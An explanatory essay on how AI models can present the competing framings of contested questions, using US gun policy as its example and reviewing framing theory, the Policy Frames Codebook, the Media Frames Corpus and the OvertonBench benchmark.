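# How AI models can present the competing framings of a contested question

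## What a framing is and how it differs from a stance

Framing an issue means selecting some of its aspects and making them prominent, in a way that suggests what the problem is and what somebody should do about it. Sociologists, psychologists and political scientists have studied framing since the 1970s, mostly in news coverage and political speech. It matters for language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, because an answer to a political question has to start from some consideration, such as a right, a death toll, a cost or a way of life. A contested question is one that informed people disagree about and that facts alone do not settle. On such questions, people often dispute the starting point before they dispute the policy.

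US gun policy is a good example. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on twenty political issues. They worded the gun issue as a choice between stricter gun control and broad Second Amendment rights. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms.

Suppose one assistant replies that the government should license handgun owners because gun deaths are preventable and licensing can reduce them, as seat-belt laws reduced deaths in cars. A second assistant also recommends licensing, but because traffickers buy guns through people with clean records and detectives need a paper trail. The two answers take the same stance, or position for or against a proposal, but the first frames the issue as public health and the second as crime. Someone who accepts the health frame will soon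 want to talk about suicide and safe storage, while someone who accepts the crime frame will want to talk about smuggling and sentencing.

Two answers can share a framing and take opposite stances. One answer supports a handgun ban because fewer guns in circulation would mean fewer guns in criminals' hands. Another opposes the ban because criminals would ignore it, leaving only law-abiding people unarmed. Both treat crime as the problem and judge the law by its effect on public safety.

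Much of the research on political bias in AI models measures only stance. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a rubric that scores answers about access to guns from 0 (opposition to essentially all regulation) to 10 (near-total prohibition). An answer that favours licensing, waiting periods or bans on some categories of weapon scores 6 or 7, so the two licensing answers above would get similar scores. That is reasonable for a measure of stance, but a model could score a balanced 5 on every gun question and still discuss guns only as a matter of crime.

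The wording of a question also frames the issue. Stray and colleagues found three versions of the gun question in an archive of opinion polls. One asked whether people favour stricter gun laws, one set gun rights against controlling gun violence, and one set the right to own guns against controlling gun ownership. They based their own question on the third version, which had appeared in 39 surveys between 1993 and 2024 and had what seemed to them the most distinct pair of options.

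Poll results differ considerably between such versions. Public Pulse's *Second Amendment and Gun Rights*, a Stanford review of national surveys, lists three polls from June and early July 2022. In the first, 70 percent gave priority to new laws to reduce gun violence and 29 percent to the right to own a wide variety of guns. In the second, 58 percent of registered voters put protecting citizens from gun violence ahead of gun rights. The third offered "controlling gun ownership" as the alternative, without mentioning violence, and 52 percent chose it against 47 percent for gun rights. A similar choice in 2024 produced 51 to 48 in favour of gun rights, while a 2025 poll that again mentioned violence found 59 percent in favour of controlling it. Different firms asked different people at different times, and Public Pulse warns that only controlled experiments could isolate the effect of the wording.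 Still, one would expect this pattern if many Americans care about both gun rights and gun violence and the wording brings one of them to mind first.

Political organisations fight openly over frames. As US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy published an advisory that called firearm violence a public health crisis. The Trump White House later ordered it removed from a government website. NRA-ILA (2025), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, welcomed the removal and described the issue as one of "criminal law and law enforcement rather than epidemics and disease control". The dispute is about which profession the issue belongs to, and NRA-ILA's description contains no claim about whether any particular gun law works.

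### Definitions from Goffman and Entman

Discussions of the concept usually start with *Frame Analysis* (1974), in which the sociologist Erving Goffman developed an idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. *Methods of Analysis* (2019) quotes Goffman's description of frames as "schemata of interpretation" with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what goes on around them. Most frames have no explicit form and provide, in Goffman's words, "only a lore of understanding, an approach, a perspective". People can therefore use a frame fluently without being able to state it.

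Goffman's cases come mostly from everyday life. In a review of his book, Davis and Gamson (1975) explain his term "keying", which applies when people turn an activity that already has a meaning into a film, a play or a cartoon, and everyone involved then sees it as something else. A frame in this sense answers the question "what is going on?" Researchers on politics shifted the question slightly. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani wrote in 1987 that frames suggest "what the controversy is about, the essence of the issue", a passage Druckman (2001) lists among rival definitions.

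Entman (1993), in *Framing*, tried to unify the scattered definitions of framing. To frame, he wrote, is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and give them more salience in a text. Salience is how noticeable, meaningful or memorable information is to the audience. Writers can increase it by placing information prominently, repeating it or associating it with familiar symbols. Salience also depends on how readers already think, so they can notice a single obscure mention of an idea that fits their thinking but miss a frequently repeated one that doesn't.

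In Entman's account, frames do four jobs: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Applied to gun policy, the four functions come apart roughly like this:

| Function | Public health frame | Constitutional rights frame | Crime frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Gun deaths and injuries, including suicides | Laws that burden a protected right | Armed offenders |
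| Diagnose the cause | Easy access to a gun in a moment of crisis | Officials who treat owners as suspects | Trafficking, theft and weak enforcement |
| Judge morally | Society is failing to prevent preventable deaths | A free citizen owes nobody a reason for owning a gun | The blame lies with the offender |
| Suggest a remedy | Safe storage, waiting periods, research | Repeal, or strict review by the courts | Tracing, prosecution, background checks |

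One sentence can perform several of these functions, and a frame in a given text need not perform all of them. For example, a magazine piece about deer hunting as something parents teach their children frames guns as culture and passes a favourable judgement on gun ownership, without naming a problem or proposing a law.

For Entman, what a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. One of his examples comes from survey research on AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. In another example, American news coverage before the Gulf War of 1991 presented a debate between people who wanted war at once and people who wanted to try sanctions first. Both sides agreed on the problem, its cause and its moral character, and US elites had tacitly agreed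 not to argue for negotiation. Reporters were therefore balancing two stances within a single frame. A language model does the same when it presents the cases for and against an assault-weapons ban and bases both on crime statistics.

Entman therefore advised journalists that adding scattered opposing facts to a story is different from challenging its dominant frame. He wanted news in which an inattentive reader could find two or more interpretations equally easily, and he thought the ordinary rules of objective reporting did not produce it.

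### Emphasis and equivalence

All the examples so far are of emphasis framing, in which two presentations stress different aspects of an issue. Psychologists also study equivalence framing, in which two presentations give logically the same information in different words. The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these participants, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants saw the same programmes described by the number of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die.

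Gun policy can be framed this way too. If background checks turned away one buyer in a hundred, a writer could report that they stop one in a hundred or clear ninety-nine. But most political framing is emphasis framing. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, cites a systematic review of political framing experiments in which about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames.

Entman used the disease experiment to illustrate his definition and was later criticized for not separating the two kinds. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, argue that a definition based on salience is too loose because it counts almost any difference between two messages as a difference of frame. An experimenter who finds an effect then cannot tell whether it comes from framing, from agenda-setting (heavy coverage making an issue seem important) or from a better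 argument in one of the messages. They want researchers to drop the general word "framing", say which type they mean and return to the concept's original foundations. Brugman sets out the replies to this argument. Logically equivalent wordings may still carry different information, because a speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy hints at their own sympathies. Politicians and journalists also use wordings that are not equivalent, so experiments limited to equivalent ones would miss most of public argument.

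Emphasis framing is the kind that matters when presenting contested questions. Treating guns as a matter of rights, crime, health or culture draws attention to different considerations, rather than rewording one fact. The objection of Cacciatore and colleagues applies somewhat less here, because it mainly concerns how to explain effects on audiences, and describing what an answer contains is a more modest task. But their complaint that scholars now use the word "frame" for virtually any category of content is still relevant. A model that answers the gun question under six headings may have offered six framings, or one framing with six subtopics. A rough test, based on Entman's functions, is whether each passage has its own account of the problem, the cause, the blame or the remedy.

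### Generic and issue-specific frames

A generic frame, such as economics, morality or conflict, can apply to many issues, while an issue-specific frame, such as gun ownership as a check on tyranny, applies to only one. Brugman takes these labels from de Vreese's *News framing* and reports that political framing experiments have used the two types about equally.

Frame and stance can overlap when a frame is narrow. *Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media* (2020) divides generic frames into narrower ones for particular issues. For guns, the Second Amendment falls under constitutionality, a God-given right to self-defence under morality, and the gun-show loophole and illegal gun possession under crime and punishment. Few people who bring up the gun-show "loophole" want to keep it open, but someone who mentions only "crime" could hold any position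 on guns. The overlap is only partial, because the same scheme has a narrow frame for school safety that covers both arming teachers and restricting guns.

A list of generic frames makes answers on different issues comparable, but it groups quite different arguments under the same frame. Issue-specific frames are closer to what people say to each other, though someone has to work them out again for every issue.

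### Frames among values, stances and arguments

Computational linguists have names for many other things that a text can reveal about its author's viewpoint. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, drew fifteen such concepts from 227 papers and asked how they relate. In one of their worked examples, the writer of a debate post asks whether criminals would really lack guns after a federal ban, and concludes that a ban "will only cause deaths of innocent citizens". The topic is gun policy, and the stance is pro-gun even though the sentiment is negative. The frame is crime and security, the values are security and the avoidance of harm, and the argument runs from the premise that criminals get round bans to the conclusion that a ban kills innocent people.

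The three authors then scored every concept from 1 to 5 on four properties: how strongly particular words signal it, how small a stretch of text expresses it, how closely it attaches to a specific person, policy or event, and how many classes researchers usually sort it into. A clustering of the scores gave four groups, which run from the general to the specific:

- values and ideology
- sentiment and stances
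- topics and media frames
- argumentation, which covers arguments, claims and opinions, along with the "semantic frames" of linguistics (who does what to whom in a sentence)

A single axis of specificity accounted for 62 percent of the variation in the scores.

The scores are less solid than the ordering suggests. The raters agreed well on the number of classes (a rank correlation of 0.80) and on the size of the stretch of text (0.77), but poorly on word signals (0.31) and on attachment to specific entities (0.26), even after they had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. This matters particularly for the boundary between frame and stance. Media frames and stances have identical averages for word signals (2.67) and for size of text (3.00). They differ in attachment to entities, where the raters hardly agreed, and in the number of classes, where they did. Stances got the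 minimum score of 1 for classes, because a stance is for, against or neutral, while media frames got 3.67. So there is little reason to insist that frames sit exactly one step below stances on the scale, and topics and stances change places when Daffara and colleagues rank the concepts along the single axis. The difference in kind between a position on a short scale (a stance) and a choice from a longer list (a frame) looks firmer.

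### Three kinds of pluralism

AI researchers have instead asked how a model that serves everybody should handle disagreement. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three answers, and most later work uses its terms.

They begin with the possible answers to a query *x*. An answer is correct if somebody can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is "suggestive, but inconclusive", or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it; developers may add restrictions of their own, for example on grounds of safety. The set of all reasonable answers is the Overton window, a name borrowed from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In symbols,

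W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R},

where Y is the set of possible answers and R the set of pairs in which *y* is a reasonable answer to *x*. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if its output satisfies

M(x) = W(x).

The output has to contain every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one. A single response can do this if it synthesises all the reasonable answers.

Because the definition of a reasonable answer contains an "or", the window includes both proposals with some evidence but few supporters and popular views with little evidence. It therefore matters whether one draws up the window by studying arguments or by asking people. The notation also leaves open what counts as one answer. If answers are stances, "stricter gun control" and "broad gun rights" nearly fill the window for the running example. If an answer is a stance together with its frame, licensing for health and licensing for policing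 are separate answers, and the window is much larger. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window can lead to false balance, in which a response presents positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

Under steerable pluralism, the model's response M(x, a) to a query *x* should instead faithfully reflect a given attribute *a*, such as a political philosophy, a culture or a value. A user could ask the model to answer the gun question as a libertarian would, and then as an emergency-room doctor would. The risk is that a broad attribute can reduce the people it stands for to a stereotype.

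A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If 59 percent of Americans put controlling gun violence first, then about 59 of every 100 sampled responses should do so. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but less useful to a person who asks once and sees only one response. Somebody must also choose the population, and judging by the polls above, the target would probably shift with the wording of *x*.

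### Base models, post-training and four views of a good answer

A model's answers depend on two stages of training. First, a base model learns only to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this objective pushes the model to learn the distribution of speech in the population that produced the text. A base model can therefore continue a passage about guns as a hunter or a trauma surgeon might. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, also called fine-tuning or alignment. This often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This method implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among the raters as noise.

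Researchers hold at least four views of how an assistant should answer a contested question. One is that a good answer covers the frames on a fixed list, such as the labels of the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of annotated news articles. Another, which underlies the benchmark OvertonBench, is that people who hold a reasonable view should find it in the answer. Stray and colleagues argue for "maximum equal approval", the answer that opposing sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. Advocates of steerable pluralism would let the user choose the framing and have the model adopt it faithfully.

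## Defining the range by a fixed list of frames

One way to define a good answer is to draw up a list of frames in advance and check whether the answer covers them. Because the list stays the same across issues, an auditor can compare a model's answers on guns with its answers on immigration. The list does not depend on which people a researcher happened to survey, and it can include framings that nobody thought to mention. If ten Americans were asked about guns, most would probably talk about rights, murder or school shootings. Few would mention the strain gunshot wounds put on a city's emergency rooms or the movement of guns between states. Both are examples in the list that computational researchers use most, so anyone checking an answer against it has to consider them.

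### The Policy Frames Codebook

The list comes from a team of political scientists and computer scientists who found the existing schemes either too general or too specific. Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) explain in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* that researchers can sort stories on any issue into "episodic" ones about a single case and "thematic" ones about a trend, but this reveals little about the content of a debate. In contrast, a well-known study of the death penalty used a long list of detailed frames, such as whether executions deter crime, that nobody could apply to smoking bans.

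The team wanted categories in between. They brainstormed a first list while reading a random sample of newspaper stories and blog posts, then tried it on front pages, television news, blogs and tweets about many issues. They revised it, showed it to colleagues and conference audiences, revised it again and ran another round of tests. The result has fourteen named categories and a fifteenth for everything else. Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Frames Codebook*, give the current names and discuss guns under each of them:

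| Category | Gun-related example |
|---|---|
| Economics | Gun sales that rise because of proposed gun control laws |
| Capacity and Resources | Chicago emergency rooms under strain from gunshot wounds |
| Morality and Ethics | Executives who refused voluntary steps to keep their guns out of the wrong hands |
| Fairness and Equality | Articles that check whether a claim about gun control is true |
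| Legality, Constitutionality, and Jurisdiction | What a "well regulated militia" means today |
| Crime and Punishment | Rising gun violence in a city |
| Security and Defense | Carrying a gun for self-defence; gun-free zones around schools |
| Health and Safety | Gun locks, training and the prevention of accidental shootings |
| Quality of Life | Stress among people who live with high rates of gun violence |
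| Cultural Identity | People in western Pennsylvania who say city-dwellers do not understand hunting |
| Public Sentiment | Polls about the Second Amendment |
| Political Factors and Implications | Lobbying by the National Rifle Association |
| Policy Description, Prescription, and Evaluation | Proposed waiting periods for gun buyers |
| External Regulation and Reputation | The movement of guns between states |
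| Other | The headline "What We Talk About When We Talk About Guns" |

The categories overlap by design, and one sentence can carry several labels. Coders also choose a single primary frame for each article, the one most likely to stick in a reader's mind. To keep stance apart from frame, they record tone separately by asking whether a staunch supporter or opponent of the policy would be pleased to see the article.

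To distinguish three of the frames, Boydstun and colleagues ask coders to imagine a dragon attacking a castle. Efforts to keep the dragon out belong to Security and Defense, along with guards, metal detectors and background checks. The attack belongs to Crime and Punishment, as do the words "murder", "killed" and "shot". Bloodshed and wounds belong to Health and Safety, as do dangers already inside the castle, such as an unlocked gun. These rules can split what most people would call one framing. Someone who treats guns as a crime problem may well want background checks, tracing and prosecution for the same reason, but background checks go under security and the other two under crime.

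The early tests went well. In hand-coded news stories about smoking, immigration and same-sex marriage, coders chose "other" as the primary frame for at most 1.5 percent of stories on any issue. On a stricter count, at least one coder marked some passage as "other" in 6 percent of the immigration stories, 6.1 percent of the smoking stories and 9.8 percent of those on same-sex marriage. A fixed list should also produce surprises, and this one did. Health came nowhere near dominating the smoking coverage, although it is the obvious frame for that issue, and legal frames surged in the late 1990s, probably because of lawsuits over lung cancer. Still, coders will rarely need "other" if the named categories are broad enough, so a low count is weak evidence that the labels are informative.

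### How the Media Frames Corpus was built

*The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) applied the list to thousands of articles so that researchers could develop and test programs that recognise frames. The first version covers immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The articles come from 13 US newspapers, including the *New York Times*, *USA Today* and the *Denver Post*, and nearly all date from 1990 to 2012. The team removed near-duplicates, hid each article's source, author and date, and cut the text to about 225 words. Nineteen undergraduates then highlighted every passage that suggested one of the 15 frames and chose a primary frame for each headline and each article.

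Annotators worked in three stages. The first covered 4,113 articles on immigration and 4,077 on smoking, most of them read by one annotator. The second covered 6,298 articles on same-sex marriage. In the third, annotators went back to the immigration articles and added more, for a total of 5,549. From the second stage on, nearly every article had at least two annotators, and the team told them each week where they disagreed.

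Card and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Agreement on the primary frame was lowest for same-sex marriage. It was significantly higher for immigration in the third stage than in the first, although only one annotator had worked on both. Agreement on exactly which words expressed which frame was much lower: 0.16 and later 0.20 for immigration, 0.23 for smoking and 0.08 for same-sex marriage. The team considers this measure too harsh, because the instructions gave little guidance on where a highlighted passage should start or stop.

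In the third stage, two annotators who had chosen different primary frames met and tried to settle on one. To test this procedure, Card and colleagues also gave the disputed articles to a second pair and obtained an alpha of 0.78 between the pairs. This figure somewhat overstates the procedure's reliability because the second pair could see the first pair's choices, and any article on which the first two annotators had agreed from the start counted as an agreement between the pairs.

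Two annotators of a *Denver Post* editorial marked exactly the same parts as economic but disagreed elsewhere. The opening paragraph reported that critics of illegal immigration have cogent arguments for effective, well-enforced policies. One annotator labelled it policy prescription and the other public opinion. The second annotator also saw a capacity frame where the first saw none. Both readings are defensible, and Card and colleagues treat such differences as information about how audiences interpret a text. But the differences also make frames harder to count. The average number per article ranged from 2.0 for one annotator to 3.7 for another.

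### Using the list on Brazilian news

The corpus later grew to include gun control, the death penalty and climate change, but the coverage of all six issues came from American news. In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) tested the list on 300 short articles from the politics and economics sections of G1, a Brazilian news portal. They hired two master's students, one Brazilian and one Portuguese, to label the articles using the codebook, shortened from 45 pages to 9. The students discussed difficult cases after each of four rounds.

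Their final agreement on the primary frame was 0.78, while agreement in the American corpus never exceeded 0.70. Daffara and colleagues offer some unflattering explanations. The same two annotators kept talking to each other, whereas the American project regularly took on new ones. They used "Other" for stories about private matters, such as President Lula's decision not to move to a particular residence before his inauguration, and this label accounted for 13 percent of the articles. They also tended to choose general frames over specific ones, which can raise agreement even when a label such as "Economic" leaves out what was distinctive about the article.

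The students used six frames fewer than 20 times each: Morality, Public Opinion, Quality of Life, Health and Safety, Capacity and Resources, and Security and Defense. They never used Cultural Identity, which Daffara and colleagues associate with the American debates about migration and guns. Some of this must be due to the choice of articles, since politics and economics pages carry few stories about health. The researchers accept that a rare frame may still be valid. They base their argument on the students' falling back on general labels, which suggests that the list lacked suitable specific ones.

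Knowledge of the country also affected how annotators labelled articles. One headline announced an adjustment to *bolsas*, meaning student scholarships. The Brazilian annotator knew that access to scholarships is a major issue in Brazil and labelled the article as policy. The Portuguese annotator thought the word referred to the stock exchange and chose "Economic". Both annotators thought the list would be usable in future work if it were adapted to the local context. Daffara and colleagues suggest replacing American examples such as Medicare with Brazilian ones and distinguishing overlapping categories more clearly.

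### Scoring a model's answer

The same list can be used to audit a chatbot. Suppose a model answers the gun question in 200 words, with 120 on legality, 60 on crime and 20 on health. The answer's coverage, the share of the reference set it includes, is 3 of the 14 named frames, or about 21 percent.

Coverage takes no account of how evenly the words are spread. Entropy does. If *pᵢ* is the share of words that goes to frame *i*, the shares here are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

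H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Raising *e* to the power H turns the entropy into an effective number of frames, here about 2.5, meaning the answer is as varied as one that divided its words equally among two and a half frames. If the model had written 180 words on legality and 10 each on crime and health, coverage would still be 3 of 14, but the effective number would drop to about 1.5.

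Three frames is normal for a text of this length. Card's annotators read excerpts of about 225 words and averaged between 2.0 and 3.7 frames. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled 1,000 news articles with the same list and found an average of 3.72 frames per article. An answer that covered all fourteen equally in 200 words would have about 14 words for each. It makes more sense to use the scores to compare models, or versions of one model, than to demand full marks.

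The numbers also depend on the coding rules. Suppose that 40 of the 120 words on legality also evaluate a licensing law, so they count as policy too. Counting them twice brings the total to 240 labelled words, raises coverage to 4 of 14 and raises the effective number of frames from 2.5 to 3.3, although the text is the same. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance how to treat overlaps.

Some labels are also very easy to qualify for. By default, a mention of the National Rifle Association counts as Public Sentiment, and the phrase "gun debate" counts as Political Factors. A model could get credit for two frames with an introductory sentence that gives the reader no information about guns. Boydstun and colleagues warn coders that "everything can be about policy" and ask them not to use the policy label everywhere.

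No published study appears to have scored chatbots' open-ended answers to contested questions against the full codebook. The closest studies use other kinds of text or other measures. For instance, *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* applies all 15 categories to model-written headlines.

The prompts in that 2025 study asked for 1,000 headlines per stance in each language, so the results describe how models frame a position they have been told to take. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) examines news text from nine models but judges its political direction, and *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) measures framing bias in model-written news summaries. An audit of chatbots would also need reliable coders. Language models could serve as coders, though imperfect ones. The best model that Daffara and colleagues tried matched at least one annotator on 59 percent of the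 Brazilian articles.

### Frames in news recommendation

The nearest tested application is in news recommendation. Most recommenders rank articles by their similarity to what a user has already clicked on. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, trained a classifier on the Media Frames Corpus, used it to give every article a primary frame, and added a second term to the ranking:

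final score = content similarity + λ × frame similarity

A positive λ gives the user more of the frames they usually read, while a negative λ favours other frames. The team tested values from −1 to 1 on click records from G1's parent company in Brazil and from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*.

On the Brazilian data, moving λ from 0 to −1 raised the distance between the recommended frames and those in the user's history from 68.8 to 78.5 on a 100-point scale. At that setting, the average user saw 1.8 frames that were new to them. Accuracy, measured as the chance that the system ranked an article the user had clicked on above one they had not clicked on, fell from 78.1 to 66.8 percent; random guessing would give 50 percent. Danish users had already seen 11.8 frames on average, compared with 3.8 for the Brazilians, and gained only 0.2 new ones.

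The Danish results raise a further doubt. Setting λ to 1 should have produced the most familiar frames, but it gave the greatest distance from the user's history (65.9, compared with 63.0 at 0 and 65.5 at −1). The classifier's labels also look unreliable. It assigned Quality of Life or Capacity and Resources to 48 percent of the Brazilian articles, although the two students had used each of these labels fewer than 20 times in 300 articles from the same portal. The students labelled only politics and economics articles, which may explain part of the gap. But the classifier also put almost no Danish articles under "Other", although about one in six was about sport. Dattawad and colleagues warn that such errors may distort their diversity scores. Click records also cannot show whether people who saw more frames understood an issue better.

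Dattawad and colleagues also discuss the ideal mix of frames. A recommender could aim to give every frame equal exposure or to match the proportions found in the news as a whole, and they regard this as a choice of values. Measuring range by entropy also involves a choice of values, because entropy is highest when every frame gets equal space. Few people would want an answer about guns to give interstate relations as much room as constitutional rights.

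### Topics, issue-specific frames and stories

Critics often complain that the codebook's labels are close to topics. "Gun makers sold more rifles last year" counts as economic, but it identifies no problem, cause, culprit or remedy, so on Entman's definition it hardly frames anything. Boydstun and colleagues partly concede this. They prefer to say that their categories capture "frame cues", which may or may not be linked to a recognisable slogan or argument. The labels also differ in kind. Daffara and colleagues point out in their later survey of perspective concepts that some, such as security, are also the names of values. One remedy is to count a frame only when the passage performs at least one of Entman's four functions. This would also exclude passing references to the "gun debate", but it would make coding slower and probably less consistent.

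Another complaint is that generic labels hide the differences people care about. The claim that an armed population is a check on tyranny and a dry summary of court rulings on licensing both fall under legality. In research on immigration recounted by Daffara and colleagues, Julia Mendelsohn and co-workers found that the cultural identity frame leaned only slightly towards liberal texts. When they divided it into immigrants as a source of cultural diversity and immigrants as a threat to national cohesion, the first was clearly liberal and the second clearly conservative. A model could therefore get credit for covering cultural identity while giving only one side's version of it.

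The codebook addresses this objection by allowing researchers to nest issue-specific frames inside the general ones. Under morality, for example, it lists both the view that a country should open its doors to those in need and the view that immigrants weaken its moral fibre. An auditor could do the same for guns, with the tyranny argument and the case law as separate entries under legality. This seems the right answer to the objection, but the list loses some of its appeal because whoever writes the issue-specific frames has to decide which arguments deserve an entry.

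A third objection is that a text also frames an issue through story, by casting people as heroes, villains and victims, as Otmakhova and Frermann (2025) argue in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*. One of their examples is an article about climate change and animals. It presents sceptical researchers as heroes and environmental activists as villains, and its message is that nature can take care of itself, though the subject alone would suggest that animals are the victims of warming.

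The two researchers analysed 100 American news articles on climate change from across the political spectrum. Annotators identified the main hero, villain and victim in each article and decided which was the focus. They also recorded whether the article favoured or opposed resolving the crisis, and which "cultural story" it fitted, such as an individualistic one that rejects outside control. These elements combined into 16 distinct narratives. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.67 for villains to 0.82 for the conflict element. Annotators who worked element by element arrived at the same narrative 63 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for those who chose directly from descriptions of the 16 narratives.

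The articles already had labels from an older scheme of five generic frames: conflict, economic, human interest, morality and resolution. Otmakhova and Frermann found little systematic correlation between these frames and the narratives. An article with an economic frame might defend fossil fuels as necessary for the economy or warn of the economic damage from warming. The narrative elements matched the outlets' politics much more closely. The overwhelming majority of articles from right-leaning outlets opposed efforts to resolve the crisis, and none from left or centre-left outlets did.

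The sample is small and covers one issue, and five generic frames are coarser than the codebook's fourteen, so the codebook might do somewhat better. But the problem clearly exists for guns. In one answer about crime, a homeowner with a pistol stops a burglar. In another, detectives trace a murder weapon to a dealer who ignored the warning signs. Both could be labeled Crime and Punishment, but readers would take very different lessons from them.

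Here too an auditor could extend the list instead of abandoning it, because hero, villain and victim are generic categories. When Otmakhova and Frermann turned to political leaders' speeches about COVID-19, they kept most of their scheme and only had to define a new set of characters. Angela Merkel's heroes included the general public, while Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister, gave the largest role to government and scientific experts.

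The influence of the people who made the list is harder to remove. The codebook depends on the judgement of a few American academics and on the news and social media posts they sampled, though not on a survey. Its labels also don't show who holds a framing, or whether anyone does. An auditor can use them to find that an answer about guns omits cultural identity, but has to consult hunters, or their writings, to learn what the missing paragraph should say.

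## Defining the range by the people who hold the views

Another way to define a good answer is to ask the people who hold the views. On this view, only people who hold an opinion can say whether an answer represents it, so researchers should ask the public what it thinks and let the holders of each opinion grade the answer. Suppose a model writes that gun ownership is an important tradition in some rural communities. An auditor using the Policy Frames Codebook would label the sentence Cultural Identity. A hunter might feel that the sentence makes a way of life sound like a folk custom and might say that the answer leaves their view out, which the auditor couldn't tell from the label.

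Asking people can also turn up opinions that no list contains. For example, a gun owner may want licences for handguns but not trust the local sheriff to issue them. A survey can find that position by reaching somebody who holds it, without anyone having to think of it in advance as the writer of a list would.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts this view into practice with OvertonBench. The benchmark keeps the definition of Overton pluralism from the paper led by Taylor Sorensen, who is also on the OvertonBench team. The team uses people's votes to estimate the set of reasonable answers, and people's ratings to decide whether a response contains each one.

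### How OvertonBench finds the viewpoints

The team recruited 1,208 English-speaking Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and chose them to resemble the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from Model Slant, a project that studies how slanted people find AI answers. The team used a pilot study with 100 participants to drop political questions that nearly everyone agreed on or few people cared about. The other 45 are about everyday values and come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people around the world wrote for chatbots. They include "Do you believe in God?" and "Is piracy theft?"

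Each participant received three questions, so about 60 people dealt with each one. They did three things:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read responses from eight models in random order and rated each from 1 to 5 on how far it represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

The first participants had no statements to vote on, so the team supplied some. Those for the political questions came from the pilot study. For the other 45, an OpenAI model wrote eight statements per question in the style of pilot participants. The range therefore doesn't come entirely from what people volunteered, though people cast all the votes.

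Poole-Dayan and colleagues identify the viewpoints from those votes, since two participants who agree and disagree with the same statements probably share an outlook, however differently they word it. They group participants with an algorithm adapted from Polis, an online platform for large public discussions. The algorithm is a version of *k*-means, a standard method that places a number of centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearest one. Ordinary *k*-means requires the number of groups to be set in advance, but this version starts from an upper limit of 10 or 20, splits off people who are far from every centre, and merges groups that are nearly the same. It compares two participants only on the statements they both voted on.

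The result depends on several settings, such as how far away a person must be to start a new group. For each question, the team tried every combination of settings and kept the one with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next one. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and the average was 0.38, which the team calls moderate separation, with some overlap between neighbouring groups.

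Poole-Dayan and colleagues could have used software to group the participants' written statements by similarity, or a language model to sort them. They preferred votes because votes let the participants show which opinions belong together and keep a model's biases out of the measurement. An early version of the project had sorted people into liberal, conservative and neutral, which the first author considered too coarse.

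### Coverage and weighted coverage

A viewpoint counts as covered if the people in its group give the response an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". For a model M and a question *x* with the set of viewpoints W(x),

Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)},

where the sum runs over all viewpoints *y* in W(x), and the term 1{y ∈ M(x)} is 1 if the response covers *y* and 0 if it doesn't. The average over all questions is the model's OvertonScore. It can reach 1 only if every group feels represented on every question.

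This formula treats a view held by two people like a view held by forty. The weighted variant replaces the equal shares with *p(y)*, the share of participants who hold the view:

Weighted coverage(M, x) = Σ p(y) · 1{y ∈ M(x)}.

The gun question has the same wording as the one Stray and colleagues used, and the votes on it produced six viewpoints. About 61 percent of participants belonged to a group that wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. About 5 percent held a mixed position, accepting regulation but affirming Second Amendment rights. A response that represents these two groups and none of the other four has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores. The other seven models scored zero on both measures, so even the large group that wanted stricter laws did not feel mostly represented by any of them.

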